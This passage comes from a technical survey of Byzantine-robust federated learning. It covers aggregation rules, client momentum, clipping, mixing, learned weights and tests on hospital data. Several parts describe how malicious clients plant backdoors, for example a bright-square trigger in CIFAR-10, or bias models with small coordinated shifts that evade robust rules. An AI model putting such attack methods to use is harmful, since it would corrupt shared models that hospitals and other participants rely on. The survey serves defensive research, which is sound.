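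Even smaller shifts were enough to plant a backdoor. With 12 of 51 clients Byzantine, Baruch and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models to misclassify any image with a bright square in one corner. The backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of such images under the three robust rules and on 7% under the mean, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 52% and 59%. The mean is still unsafe, because a single attacker can destroy the model by sending a large enough vector. In another test, on handwritten digits with larger shifts, the backdoor also worked every time under the mean.

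In nearly all these tests, attackers controlled at least a fifth of the clients, which may be hard to achieve in practice. The tests still show that a rule can satisfy its guarantee in every round and produce a poor model.

### Why a rule without memory cannot separate bias from noise

A small shift does more damage than random noise of the same size because it always points the same way. Suppose the noise in the server's output has a standard deviation of 0.1 per round and the attackers add a bias of 0.1. The bias is hard to notice in one round. Over 100 rounds, the noise adds up to about 1, because most of it cancels, while the bias adds up to 10. The model drifts until the gradient of the loss is large enough to offset the bias.

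Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that every rule without memory is vulnerable to such attacks. Their argument has four parts:

1. Honest gradients are noisy, and a rare, unusual gradient may carry information that the model needs.
2. A rule that uses only the current round's updates can't connect them to what the same clients sent before. Shuffling the updates among the clients in any round wouldn't change the result. This is true of every rule in the preceding table.
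3. Byzantine clients can imitate the rare honest gradients, in the same numbers that chance would produce.
4. The server then receives the same collections of updates in two situations that call for different models. It returns the same model in both, so it is wrong in at least one.

For example, suppose 160 clients train a model with one parameter $w$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the first situation, all clients are honest. Each sends the gradient $w$ with probability 29/30 and $w - 5.5$ otherwise, perhaps because it has drawn a rare kind of example. The average gradient is $w - 0.18$, so the best model is $w = 0.18$. In the second situation, honest clients always send $w$ and the best model is $w = 0$, but 32 clients are Byzantine. In each round, about five of them send $w - 5.5$, with the number varying as it would by chance in the first situation. However long the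 server trains, the model it returns is at least 0.09 away from the best model in at least one of the two situations.

In general, if the loss curves upwards at a rate $\lambda$, a memoryless rule can be left with an excess loss of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest gradient. More rounds don't reduce this, and it grows without limit as the loss gets flatter. This doesn't contradict Allouah and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the remaining error without claiming that it vanishes.

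The server could tell the two situations apart if it kept a record of which client sent each gradient. After 300 rounds in the first situation, each of the 160 clients would have sent the unusual gradient about ten times. In the second, each attacker would have sent it about 50 times, if the attackers took turns evenly, and the other 128 clients would never have sent it.

This defense helps only if the same clients are Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those with memory, if attackers can change identity between rounds. They suggest registering participants in advance, which is realistic for hospitals but harder for anonymous phones.

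The theorem also requires $f \ge 4(1+\ln T)$ for a run of $T$ rounds, so a run of 1,000 rounds must have at least 32 attackers for it to apply. It doesn't strictly apply to a consortium of ten hospitals, or even to the 25-client experiments in the same paper. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, caution that such lower bounds don't mean that memoryless algorithms fail on every problem. A server can reduce $\sigma^2$ without memory by having clients use larger batches, though this requires more computation. The local steps in FedAvg have a similar effect.

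### Client momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to have each client send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If $g_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s gradient in round $t$, the client computes

$$m_{i,t} = \beta\, m_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_{i,t}, \qquad m_{i,0}=0,$$

and sends $m_{i,t}$, its momentum. With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the next 0.081 and so on, which is roughly an average over ten rounds.

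If the noise is independent from round to round, this average eventually has a variance of

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2,$$

a formula that *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) derives in slightly different notation. The variance falls to 1/19 for $\beta = 0.9$ and to 1/199 for $\beta = 0.99$. In standard deviations, the spread is about 4.4 and 14 times smaller. Averaging a constant bias doesn't reduce it, so a shift that was hidden among single gradients now stands out. Attackers can respond by making smaller shifts, but these do less harm.

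Suppose the three honest values in Xie and colleagues' first example, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, differ only because of noise. With momentum at $\beta=0.9$, typical honest values would be 0.054, 0.1 and 0.146. The two attackers can still force the median down to the smallest honest value, but that is now 0.054, so the model moves in the right direction.

Momentum also resolves the problem in the example with 160 clients. If the clients average over many rounds while the model changes little, every client's momentum in the first situation is close to $w-0.18$. In the second, the 128 honest clients send $w$ and the attackers' averages are near $w-0.9$. The median is approximately right in both situations.

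The clients must do this averaging before the server aggregates. Many training systems already use momentum, but apply it on the server to the combined gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* draws the same distinction. Momentum on the server smooths the aggregation rule's output, but the rule still receives single gradients with their full spread, and the combined gradients that the server averages already contain the attackers' bias.

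The main drawback of averaging over time is lag. Each momentum vector includes gradients computed at earlier models, so it can be out of date if the model moves quickly. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem therefore sets $1-\beta$ in proportion to the learning rate, so heavier averaging requires smaller steps. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, clients average their momentum a second time, which roughly halves the remaining noise variance when $\beta$ is close to 1.

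### Centred clipping

Momentum works with any of the earlier rules, but Karimireddy and colleagues also propose a new one, centred clipping. The server starts from its output in the previous round, $v$, and computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\right).$$

If a client's vector is within a distance $\tau$ of $v$, the server uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the server shortens its difference from $v$ to length $\tau$. Each client can therefore move the output by at most $\tau/n$, and $f$ attackers can move it by at most $f\tau/n$. Plain norm clipping also shortens long updates, but measures their length from zero instead of from the last aggregate.

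If every vector is within the radius $\tau$ of $v$, the output is the mean. If every vector is outside it, each client pulls $v$ with equal force, as in the geometric median. The server can repeat the calculation with $v_{\text{new}}$ in place of $v$, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass is often enough. Each pass takes time of order $nd$, much less than Krum needs when there are many clients.

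The median, the geometric median and Krum can fail even without attackers, which is one reason for a new rule. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. Sixteen clients with the same mix of classes each computed gradients from one image at a time. The three rules reached only about 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common classes, because they treated gradients from rarer digits as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

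Clipping doesn't replace momentum. Suppose the last aggregate in Xie and colleagues' example was 0.1 and $\tau = 0.2$. One pass of clipping gives 0.02, which still has the right sign, but repeated passes over the same five values approach −0.1, the same wrong answer the median gives. Momentum reduces the spread of the values, and if the radius is reduced in proportion, one pass gives 0.08 and further passes never bring the result below 0.054. When Karimireddy and colleagues tested robust rules without momentum, every rule they tried, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy under Baruch and colleagues' attack.

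### What the theorems guarantee

For centred clipping, the guarantee applies when at most a tenth of the clients are Byzantine and the honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution. If $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, $\bar m$ is the honest average and $v_\ell$ is the output after $\ell$ passes, then

$$\mathbb E\|v_\ell-\bar m\|^2 \;\le\; 3\left(9.7\,\frac fn\right)^{\ell}\mathbb E\|v_0-\bar m\|^2 \;+\; 4000\,\frac fn\,\rho^2 .$$

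The first term is the effect of the starting point, which fades by 90% per pass if 1% of clients are Byzantine, but by only 3% if 10% are. In the second term, the error is proportional to the attackers' share, so unlike Krum's worst-case error, it becomes small when there are few attackers. However, the constant in this term is so large that with 10% of clients Byzantine, the bound allows an error twenty times the typical distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constant.

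Malinovsky and colleagues point out that the proof also needs a radius that depends on $\rho$. The server can't measure $\rho$ directly because it doesn't know which vectors are honest. This may matter less in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues varied the radius from 0.1 to 1,000 and found that accuracy hardly changed, although they ran this test without momentum.

A second theorem covers the whole training run, for client momentum combined with any rule whose squared error is at most a constant times $(f/n)\rho^2$. Leaving out constants, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most about

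$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\frac fn\right)} .$$

This falls to zero as $T$ grows, which no memoryless rule can guarantee. But the expression in brackets is $1+f$ times as large as it would be without attackers, so with five attackers the server needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Adding honest clients helps, but the term $f/n$ does not shrink if the attackers' share stays the same.

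This result requires $\beta$ to approach 1 and the learning rate to fall as the planned run gets longer. The theorem also assumes that every client takes part in every round and that all clients' data come from the same distribution.

### Tests of the combination

Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, using four attacks, five robust rules and three levels of momentum ($\beta = 0$, 0.9 and 0.99). Momentum generally improved speed and accuracy, especially under the two 2019 attacks, and $\beta = 0.99$ made training more stable. Centred clipping was best in almost every test. With momentum, it nearly matched the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers, even under those two attacks.

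The paper's main text gives 11 attackers for Xie and colleagues' attack and five for the others, but its appendix gives 11 for all of them. Either way, the share of attackers was well above the one-tenth limit in the theorem for centred clipping, so the rule tolerated more attackers than its guarantee covers. However, the clients all had similar data, and the attackers used existing attacks that had not been adapted to momentum.

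Not all other ways of using memory are safe. Karimireddy and colleagues compared centred clipping with Safeguard, which tracks clients over time and removes suspicious ones. Safeguard uses earlier rounds to decide whose updates to accept, so a client that has behaved well can get one enormous vector through before the server removes the client. In a test with four attackers among ten clients, this attack ruined the model beyond recovery under Safeguard, while centred clipping withstood it even without momentum.

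Client momentum is still a standard component. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* combines it with Muon, a recent optimiser for large neural networks. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) uses one momentum average on the client to reduce sampling noise and another on the server to control the noise added for privacy.

### When clients seldom return

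Momentum requires storing a vector of $d$ numbers per client between rounds. This is manageable for ten hospitals that take part in every round, but much harder for phones. If the server selects 300 phones per round from a million, each phone takes part about once in 3,300 rounds. A phone that takes part only once sends $(1-\beta)g$, a scaled-down copy of its gradient $g$. The scaling shrinks signal and noise equally, so momentum doesn't help. A phone that returns may mix its new gradient with one from a model that is thousands of rounds old.

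Partial participation can also let attackers outnumber honest clients in some rounds. If five of 25 clients are Byzantine and each client has a 10% chance of being selected, this happens in about one round in 13.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) addresses both problems by keeping the momentum on the server. Its method, DeMoA, stores the latest vector from every client and applies the robust rule to all $n$ vectors each round, including those from absent clients. Attackers then remain a minority of the vectors being aggregated, even if they are a majority of the clients selected. If the server selects each client with probability $p$ and new gradients have weight $\alpha$, it multiplies an absent client's stored vector by $1-\alpha p$ each round, so old information fades.

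Otsuka and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, a fifth of them Byzantine, and 10% participation. When they applied centred clipping to only the selected clients, training collapsed during the first pass through the data, with or without client momentum. DeMoA remained stable and had the best accuracy in most tests, but it did poorly with some other aggregation rules. Its designers leave attacks aimed specifically at the stored vectors to future work.

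The theorem for DeMoA covers a much smaller share of Byzantine clients than these tests used. In a simplified example without sampling noise, Otsuka and colleagues' condition limits that share to $1/(600(1-p))$, or about 0.2% of clients at 10% participation, while the experiments had a hundred times as many. They call the condition mild because it doesn't tighten further as participation falls.

DeMoA is unlikely to work for phones. For a model with a million parameters, storing one vector for each of a million phones would take four terabytes, and Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that memory could be a problem at scale. The stored vectors would be individual updates, which the Android system avoids writing to storage. The method also relies on old gradients still being roughly correct, which is plausible after ten rounds but much less so after 3,300.

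*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) uses clipping to limit the damage in rounds when attackers have a majority. In its tests, attackers used those rounds to try to pull the model back to its starting point, and no robust rule withstood this without clipping. It includes the caveat that other attacks might hurt clipping more than methods without it. Otsuka and colleagues object that the provable version of this approach needs very large batches or full gradients. They tested a version with momentum and found that clipping reduced accuracy even without attackers unless they chose the clipping radius carefully.

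Hospitals and other institutions avoid most of these difficulties. Their main problem is that their data differ. Momentum removes the noise in a client's own gradients, so each client's average approaches the true gradient on that client's data. If two hospitals treat different patients, those true gradients differ, and averaging over more rounds doesn't remove the difference. An attacker can still pass off a malicious update as part of this normal variation between clients.

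## Robust aggregation when honest clients hold different data

When honest clients have different data, a robust rule can do harm even if nobody attacks. Suppose five honest hospitals train a model with one parameter. The best value is 0 for patients at three of the hospitals and 1 for patients at the other two, so the hospitals send updates of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.4, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 0, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end returns 0.33.

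The trained model has the same bias. If each hospital's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and its own best value, plain averaging settles at 0.4, with an average loss of 0.12, while the median stays at 0, with an average loss of 0.20. Switching from averaging to the median raises the loss for the two minority hospitals from 0.18 to 0.50. Client momentum doesn't help, because none of the disagreement between hospitals is noise.

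### A floor under every algorithm

A better aggregation rule would have to tell an honest hospital with unusual data from a malicious one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calls the server's inability to do this the fundamental limitation of Byzantine-robust federated learning.

Suppose nine of ten hospitals train honestly on data whose best parameter value is 0, so the right model is 0. Hospital 10 is Byzantine and computes its updates as if its best value were 1. Now suppose hospital 10 is honest and its best value really is 1, while hospital 1 is Byzantine and computes its updates as if its best value were 0. The honest hospitals are now eight with a best value of 0 and one with a best value of 1, so the right model is their average, 1/9, or about 0.11. In both cases the server receives the same ten updates every round, so it trains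 the same model. That model must be off by at least 0.056 in at least one of the cases. Keeping a record of each client doesn't help, because hospital 10 behaves consistently throughout.

For any $n$ and $f$, the squared distance between the two right models is $f/(n-2f)$ times $G^2$, the variance of the honest gradients in the second case. This is the same ratio that sets the smallest possible robustness coefficient $\kappa$. An algorithm can at best split its error between the two cases. For this loss, the length of the gradient equals the distance from the right model, so in at least one case the squared gradient at the end of training is no less than

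$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2 \;\ge\; \frac14\cdot\frac fn\,G^2 .$$

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) states the last expression as a lower bound for every learning algorithm. The bound grows in proportion to the attackers' share and quadruples if the differences between clients double.

Known upper bounds are far above this floor. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows a squared gradient of up to $36\kappa G^2$ after long training. If a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, they prove $\kappa = 4$ for their own rule, which gives a bound of $144\,G^2$, compared with a floor of $0.05\,G^2$. They call the result order-optimal, which means only that both expressions scale with $f/n$ when $f/n$ is small.

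### Averaging before aggregating

One way to protect a minority is to mix the updates before applying the robust rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi found that median-type rules favour groups of similar clients, and proposed bucketing in response. The server splits the updates at random into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages.

With five hospitals and groups of two, one hospital is left over and forms its own group. The median of the three averages is 0.5 with probability 4/5 and 0 with probability 1/5. The server draws new groups each round, so over many rounds the median is 0.4 on average, the same as the mean.

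The drawback of bucketing is that one attacker spoils a whole group. With groups of two, attackers can spoil half the groups once they make up a quarter of the clients, so the breakdown point falls from 1/2 to 1/4. In Wang and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits with 20 clients, rules with bucketing failed when more than four clients were Byzantine, while the same rules without bucketing tolerated at least six.

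Bucketing is therefore useful mainly when attackers are rare. For the geometric median with 20 clients and one attacker, the bound on $\kappa$ is 4.5. Averaging clients in pairs leaves ten averages, one of them bad, which raises the bound to 5.1. But the averages have only about half the variance, so the permitted squared error falls by roughly 40%. With four attackers, the bound rises from 7.1 to 36, which is too much for the halved variance to offset.

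Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, chooses the groups by distance. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. For the five hospitals with $f=1$, each 0 becomes the average of 0, 0, 0 and 1, or 0.25, and each 1 becomes the average of 1, 1, 0 and 0, or 0.5. The median of the mixed updates is 0.25, closer to the mean of 0.4. With $f=2$, each 0 is averaged only with the other two 0s and stays at 0, so the median is 0 again.

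If the original rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the mixed version has a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(1+\kappa),$$

which shrinks along with the attackers' share. For Krum with 100 clients and one attacker, the coefficient is at least 0.98 without mixing and at most 0.56 with it. With 20 clients and four attackers, however, the bound rises from 7.8 to 17.6. Wang and colleagues give the condition for a guaranteed improvement as $f/n < \kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which no rule can meet if more than a ninth of the clients are Byzantine.

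Mixing can still help in practice beyond that limit. When Wang and colleagues distributed half of the digit images by label and the rest at random, several rules with mixing stayed accurate with nine Byzantine clients out of 20. Mixing worked less well as clients' data became more different, and the rules combined with it failed when 30% of clients were Byzantine and more than 80% of images were distributed by label. With data this different, an honest client's nearest neighbours easily include attackers. Mixing also requires computing the distance between every pair of updates, as Krum does.

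### Adaptive clipping and the truncated-quadratic rule

Centred clipping uses a radius $\tau$ to limit how far each client can pull the server's estimate. A smaller radius restricts attackers more, but it also shrinks honest updates from the minority of clients whose data is unusual. Adaptive clipping resets the radius each round using the updates the server has just received.

Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping is $(f,\kappa)$-robust for any $f<n/2$ if, in each pass,

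$$\tau^2=\frac{n-f}{f}\,(D^2+V), \qquad\text{with}\qquad \kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}},\quad \delta=\frac fn ,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the current estimate to the honest average and $V$ is the variance of the honest updates. The server knows neither $D$ nor $V$. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the honest average with the coordinate-wise median. For the variance, they take each parameter's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the clients' values from their median, and add up the squares.

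This estimate can miss a minority of clients. For the five hospitals, the median is 0 and the distances from it are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the median absolute deviation is 0. The estimated variance and the radius are then zero, and a server that starts from the median stays there. Real updates never agree this exactly, but the estimate for each parameter still reflects the spread of the majority.

Clipping is biased even with the correct radius. Suppose eight honest clients send −1, eight send 1, and four attackers send 1,000. If the server starts from the honest average of 0, the radius is 2, and the attackers move the estimate by $0.2\times2=0.4$ in one pass. After repeated passes, the estimate settles at 0.58. The squared bias is then 1/3 of the honest variance. This ratio equals $f/(n-2f)$, with $f=4$ attackers among $n=20$ clients. No rule has a smaller worst-case ratio, although Wang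 and colleagues present this bias as the reason clipping fails.

Their own rule leaves out distant clients altogether. Each client's penalty grows with its squared distance from the estimate up to $\tau$ and is constant beyond it, hence the name truncated-quadratic. The server computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\|u_i-v\|\le\tau}(u_i-v).$$

Attackers who send 1,000 now have no effect, but those who send 1.99 are inside the radius and move the estimate by almost 0.4, as they would under clipping. This is consistent with the theory, which gives both rules the same $\kappa$. When more than about 5% of clients are Byzantine, this $\kappa$ is higher than the one Wang and colleagues list for the trimmed mean, so the case for the new rule depends on experiments.

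They tested it on handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with 25 clients, four of them Byzantine. They assigned half of the digit images and 40% of the photographs to clients by label. The table gives accuracy in per cent under Baruch and colleagues' small shifts and under large reversed gradients. For clipping, Wang and colleagues tested an equivalent rule based on the Huber loss.

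| Rule | Digits, small shifts | Digits, large reversed | Photographs, small shifts | Photographs, large reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-quadratic | 93.4 | 96.4 | 69.1 | 68.2 |
| Huber (clipping) | 95.1 | 80.2 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 92.7 | 86.8 | 57.8 | 51.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 92.8 | 75.4 | 66.7 | 46.8 |
| Geometric median | 92.3 | 91.1 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| Krum | 92.3 | 93.8 | 39.9 | 46.0 |

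The truncated-quadratic rule had a large advantage against reversed gradients. Wang and colleagues scaled these gradients up, to seven times the length of the honest average in the digits test, and a rule that discards distant updates should do well against them. Clipping did slightly better against small shifts. The truncated-quadratic rule also remained accurate when the experimenters set the expected number of attackers to the largest possible value, a setting that made the trimmed mean and Krum less accurate under some attacks.

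Truncation is harsher than clipping on an honest hospital with unusual patients, because a hospital beyond the cutoff loses all of its influence rather than part of it. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their tests don't show how often truncation excludes such hospitals.

### How many clients to sample

If the server samples clients, the attackers' share that matters is their share of the sample, which varies from round to round. Suppose 10% of a large population is Byzantine and the server samples ten clients per round. The chance that at least half of the sample is Byzantine is

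$$\sum_{j=5}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,10-j}\approx 0.16\%.$$

Over 500 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is $1-(1-0.0016)^{500}$, or about 56%. With 20 clients per round, the chance falls to 0.4%, but it rises to 73% if 20% of the population is Byzantine.

In their 2024 analysis of client sampling, Allouah and colleagues give a sample size that is always sufficient. If a share $b$ of all clients is Byzantine and every one of $T$ rounds is to have an honest majority with probability $p$, the server should sample about

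$$\frac{2\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{\ln\frac{1}{4b(1-b)}}+2$$

clients per round. For $b=0.1$, $T=500$ and $p=0.99$, this gives the 26 clients in their experiment. The number of clients in the population doesn't appear, and ten times as many rounds would require only about five more clients per round. The attackers' share matters much more. The formula asks for 57 clients at $b=0.2$ and about 600 at $b=0.4$. It is somewhat cautious, since in their test with 20% of clients Byzantine, training failed only below 30 clients per round.

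Training can work only if most of the sampled clients are honest. The server needs a larger sample to keep the remaining error of the same order as if every client took part, for example 186 out of 1,000 clients when 200 are Byzantine. Its aggregation rule must then tolerate 65 attackers, which makes $f/(n-2f)$ 1.16, compared with 0.33 for the whole population. The error can therefore be more than three times as large and still count as the same order.

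Extra local steps reduce the effect of noise but not the effect of differences between clients' data. The theorem for robust FedAvg contains the sum $\sigma^2/K+6G^2$, where $K$ is the number of local steps. If $\sigma^2$ is 30 times $G^2$, going from 5 to 35 steps lowers this sum from $12G^2$ to $6.9G^2$, and no number of steps brings it below $6G^2$.

### Learned weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object that most robust methods give equal weight to all the clients they keep, even if removing the others has left some kinds of data underrepresented. Their method, FedLAW, learns the weights together with the model. If $J_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $\lambda_i$ its weight, the server tries to solve

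$$\min_{w,\lambda}\;\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i J_i(w),$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, none exceeds a cap $t$, and at most $s$ are above zero. Each update of the model takes two exchanges with the clients:

1. Clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. Clients return their loss and gradient at the trial model.
3. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the combined direction and lowers the weights of those with high losses. It keeps the $s$ largest weights and adjusts them to satisfy the cap.
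4. The server updates the real model with the new weights.

Parsa and colleagues argue that faster convergence can make up for the second exchange.

This objective may not help a minority, because the server can reduce the weighted loss by dropping the clients that are hardest to fit. In the five-hospital example, if the server must weight four hospitals equally, it minimizes the loss by dropping one of the two hospitals at 1 and setting the model to 0.25. If it must weight three equally, it drops both and sets the model to 0. Adaptive weights could correct an imbalance among the remaining clients, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

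FedLAW's guarantee bounds the distance between the expected output and the true average gradient, assuming that no attacker sends a longer vector than the longest honest one. The server can approximate this condition by clipping. The bound contains a factor of $\sqrt f$, so it grows with the number of clients even if the attackers' share stays the same. With 80 attackers among 200 clients, the bound is at least 18 times the bound on how much honest clients' expected gradients differ. The guarantee ensures that training moves in a useful direction only if the true gradient is longer than FedLAW's bound.

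FedLAW's experimental results are more encouraging. Parsa and colleagues tested it with 200 clients, made 10% to 40% of them malicious and distributed images unevenly by label. On CIFAR-10, with 40% malicious clients and data that differed moderately between clients, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy under label flipping, while the best alternative, Bulyan, reached 62.2%. When the data differed more and attackers reversed their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the best alternative 56.2%. Against Baruch and colleagues' attack, which uses small shifts, FedLAW only matched the strongest alternatives. The comparison puts Bulyan at a disadvantage, because its conditions allow at most 49 attackers among 200 clients and these tests had 80.

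The weights usually settled within 20 rounds. This helps if the same clients attack from the start, but a client that behaves well at first and attacks later might keep its weight for some time.

### A shared representation with personal heads

The floor applies when all clients must share one model. Toso and colleagues avoid it by splitting the model. All clients share the layers that turn an input into a list of features (the representation), and each client keeps its own final linear layer (the head), which turns the features into a prediction. In every round, each client fits its head to its own data, computes a gradient for the shared layers on a separate batch, and sends the momentum of that gradient. The server applies a robust rule only to the shared part.

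In the example with ten hospitals, hospital 10 could keep a head suited to its own patients, so the server would not have to decide whether those patients are real. More generally, if some representation fits every client once each has its own head, the honest clients' gradients for the shared layers all approach zero near that solution. The spread of honest gradients that attackers can hide in then shrinks during training, whereas with a single model it stays at $G^2$.

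Toso and colleagues prove that the remaining error falls with more rounds and more data per client, and that differences between clients add no permanent error term. The theorem assumes that a suitable shared representation exists, that training starts close to it and stays there, and that every client fits its head exactly. It also requires $\kappa$ to be below a threshold, which in practice means that only a small share of clients can be attackers.

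Each round of the image tests had 50 honest and five Byzantine clients, and the server used nearest-neighbour mixing with either Krum or the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, with two of the ten classes per client, personal heads raised average accuracy on clients' own test images by 38 to 42 percentage points. For example, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 88.5% with Krum when Byzantine clients copied an honest one. On handwritten characters divided by writer, the gain was 19 to 22 points. On exam scores from 139 schools, with 20 honest and five Byzantine schools per round, personal heads cut the squared error by between 4% and 18%.

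The CIFAR-10 gain overstates the benefit for robustness. A personal head only has to distinguish its client's two classes, while the shared model has to distinguish all ten. A client with equal numbers of examples from each class could score 50% by always guessing the same one, which is already better than the shared model. The exam scores are a fairer test because every school predicts the same quantity, and the improvement there was much smaller.

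### Four to six hospitals

Most of these tests used at least 20 clients and split the data artificially. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, instead used three medical datasets that keep each institution's records together. The tasks were predicting heart disease with data from four hospitals, predicting breast cancer survival with data from six regions, and classifying skin lesions with data from six centres. Over 54,214 training runs, Malkani made each client the attacker in turn, and also each pair of clients in the two datasets with six. All the models were linear, and those for skin lesions used image features from a fixed, pretrained network.

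Several rules don't work with so few clients. The table uses the conditions from the original papers.

| Rule | 4 hospitals, $f=1$ | 6 hospitals, $f=1$ | 6 hospitals, $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median, centred clipping | valid | valid | valid |
| Trimmed mean | same as median | valid | same as median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Bulyan | invalid | invalid | invalid |

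No rule is valid with two attackers among four hospitals, because the honest hospitals are not a majority. Excluding Krum is less clearly justified, since Bareilles and colleagues' version, which counts one more neighbour, has a proven coefficient of at most 8.7 with four hospitals and one attacker. Bucketing in groups of two leaves only two averages from four hospitals and three from six, so it can tolerate one attacker among six hospitals but none among four.

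Weighting hospitals by their number of patients, as FedAvg does, creates another problem in a robust rule. In the skin dataset, one centre has 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median or weighted geometric median then always returns that centre's value, so the other five centres have practically no influence even when everyone is honest. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under FedAvg. Each of the five smaller centres would have lost less than one percentage point of accuracy by leaving the federation, since the model hardly depended on them.

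When the largest centre attacked, it controlled the result under the weighted median, and balanced accuracy (the average over lesion types) fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Weighted centred clipping also failed because the attacker had more influence than all the honest centres combined. Malkani recommends selecting or trimming updates without weights, then applying the weights only to those that remain. The attack itself lowered balanced accuracy by only 3.0 points for the weighted trimmed mean and 1.7 points for weighted Multi-Krum, which both work this way. These tests assumed that hospitals report their sizes honestly.

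The next table gives results when the server is set up to handle an attacker but none is present. The survival score is the percentage of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. In every row except the first, all hospitals have equal weight.

| Rule | Heart disease, accuracy | Breast cancer, correctly ranked pairs | Skin lesions, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (weighted by size) | 74.3 | 82.6 | 54.8 |
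| Mean | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | invalid | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | invalid | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Malkani concludes that centred clipping barely reduces performance, which is true compared with the unweighted mean. An operator switching from FedAvg would also lose the benefit of weighting by size, and performance on the skin images would fall by 5.4 points. Krum did worst because it outputs a single hospital's update. On the breast cancer data, it chose Canada, the smallest region (40 patients), 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had chosen all regions equally.

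The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping all reduce the influence of hospitals whose updates are far from the rest. On the heart data, the hospital that lost influence was Switzerland, which had 30 training patients and between half and two-thirds of an equal share. On the skin images, the largest centre lost influence, falling to less than half of an equal share under the median and geometric median. The smallest centre gained influence, and its accuracy was 91.3% under the geometric median, compared with 76.6% under the unweighted mean. An operator can't predict from size alone which hospitals will lose influence, and has to check accuracy at each one.

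Malkani also repeated each run without the attacking hospital to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of that hospital's honest data. Accuracy under the median fell by about 19 points when the attacker was Cleveland, which has 41% of the heart patients. Leaving Cleveland out caused a drop of the same size, so the attack itself did almost no damage. When the largest skin centre attacked, the median lost 7.5 points from the missing data and 3.8 from the attack, while the unweighted mean lost 10.6 and 8.5.

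Robust rules gave little protection overall on the heart data. Averaged over attackers and attacks, accuracy was 64% to 65% under the unweighted robust rules and 64.3% under the unweighted mean. Attackers who stayed within one standard deviation of the honest average barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under the mean, but lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points under the median. These results don't show that the mean is safe, because none of the attacks used the enormous vectors that can destroy it.

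## How the rules perform in tests and how likely the attacks are in practice

Researchers who propose a robust rule usually choose which attacks and competing rules to test it against, so published results are hard to compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under common conditions. They trained one network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a larger one on photographs (CIFAR-10), and varied whether clients had similar or different data and whether each client took one or several local steps per round. Their illustrated data splits are for 20 clients, and every client took part in every round.

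The first two columns of the table give average accuracy in per cent when attackers send false updates. The last column gives the average success rate of data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors, so lower is better. Without an attack, the defences averaged 95.1% accuracy on digits and 71.2% on photographs. DnC is a spectral filter that examines a random sample of the parameters.

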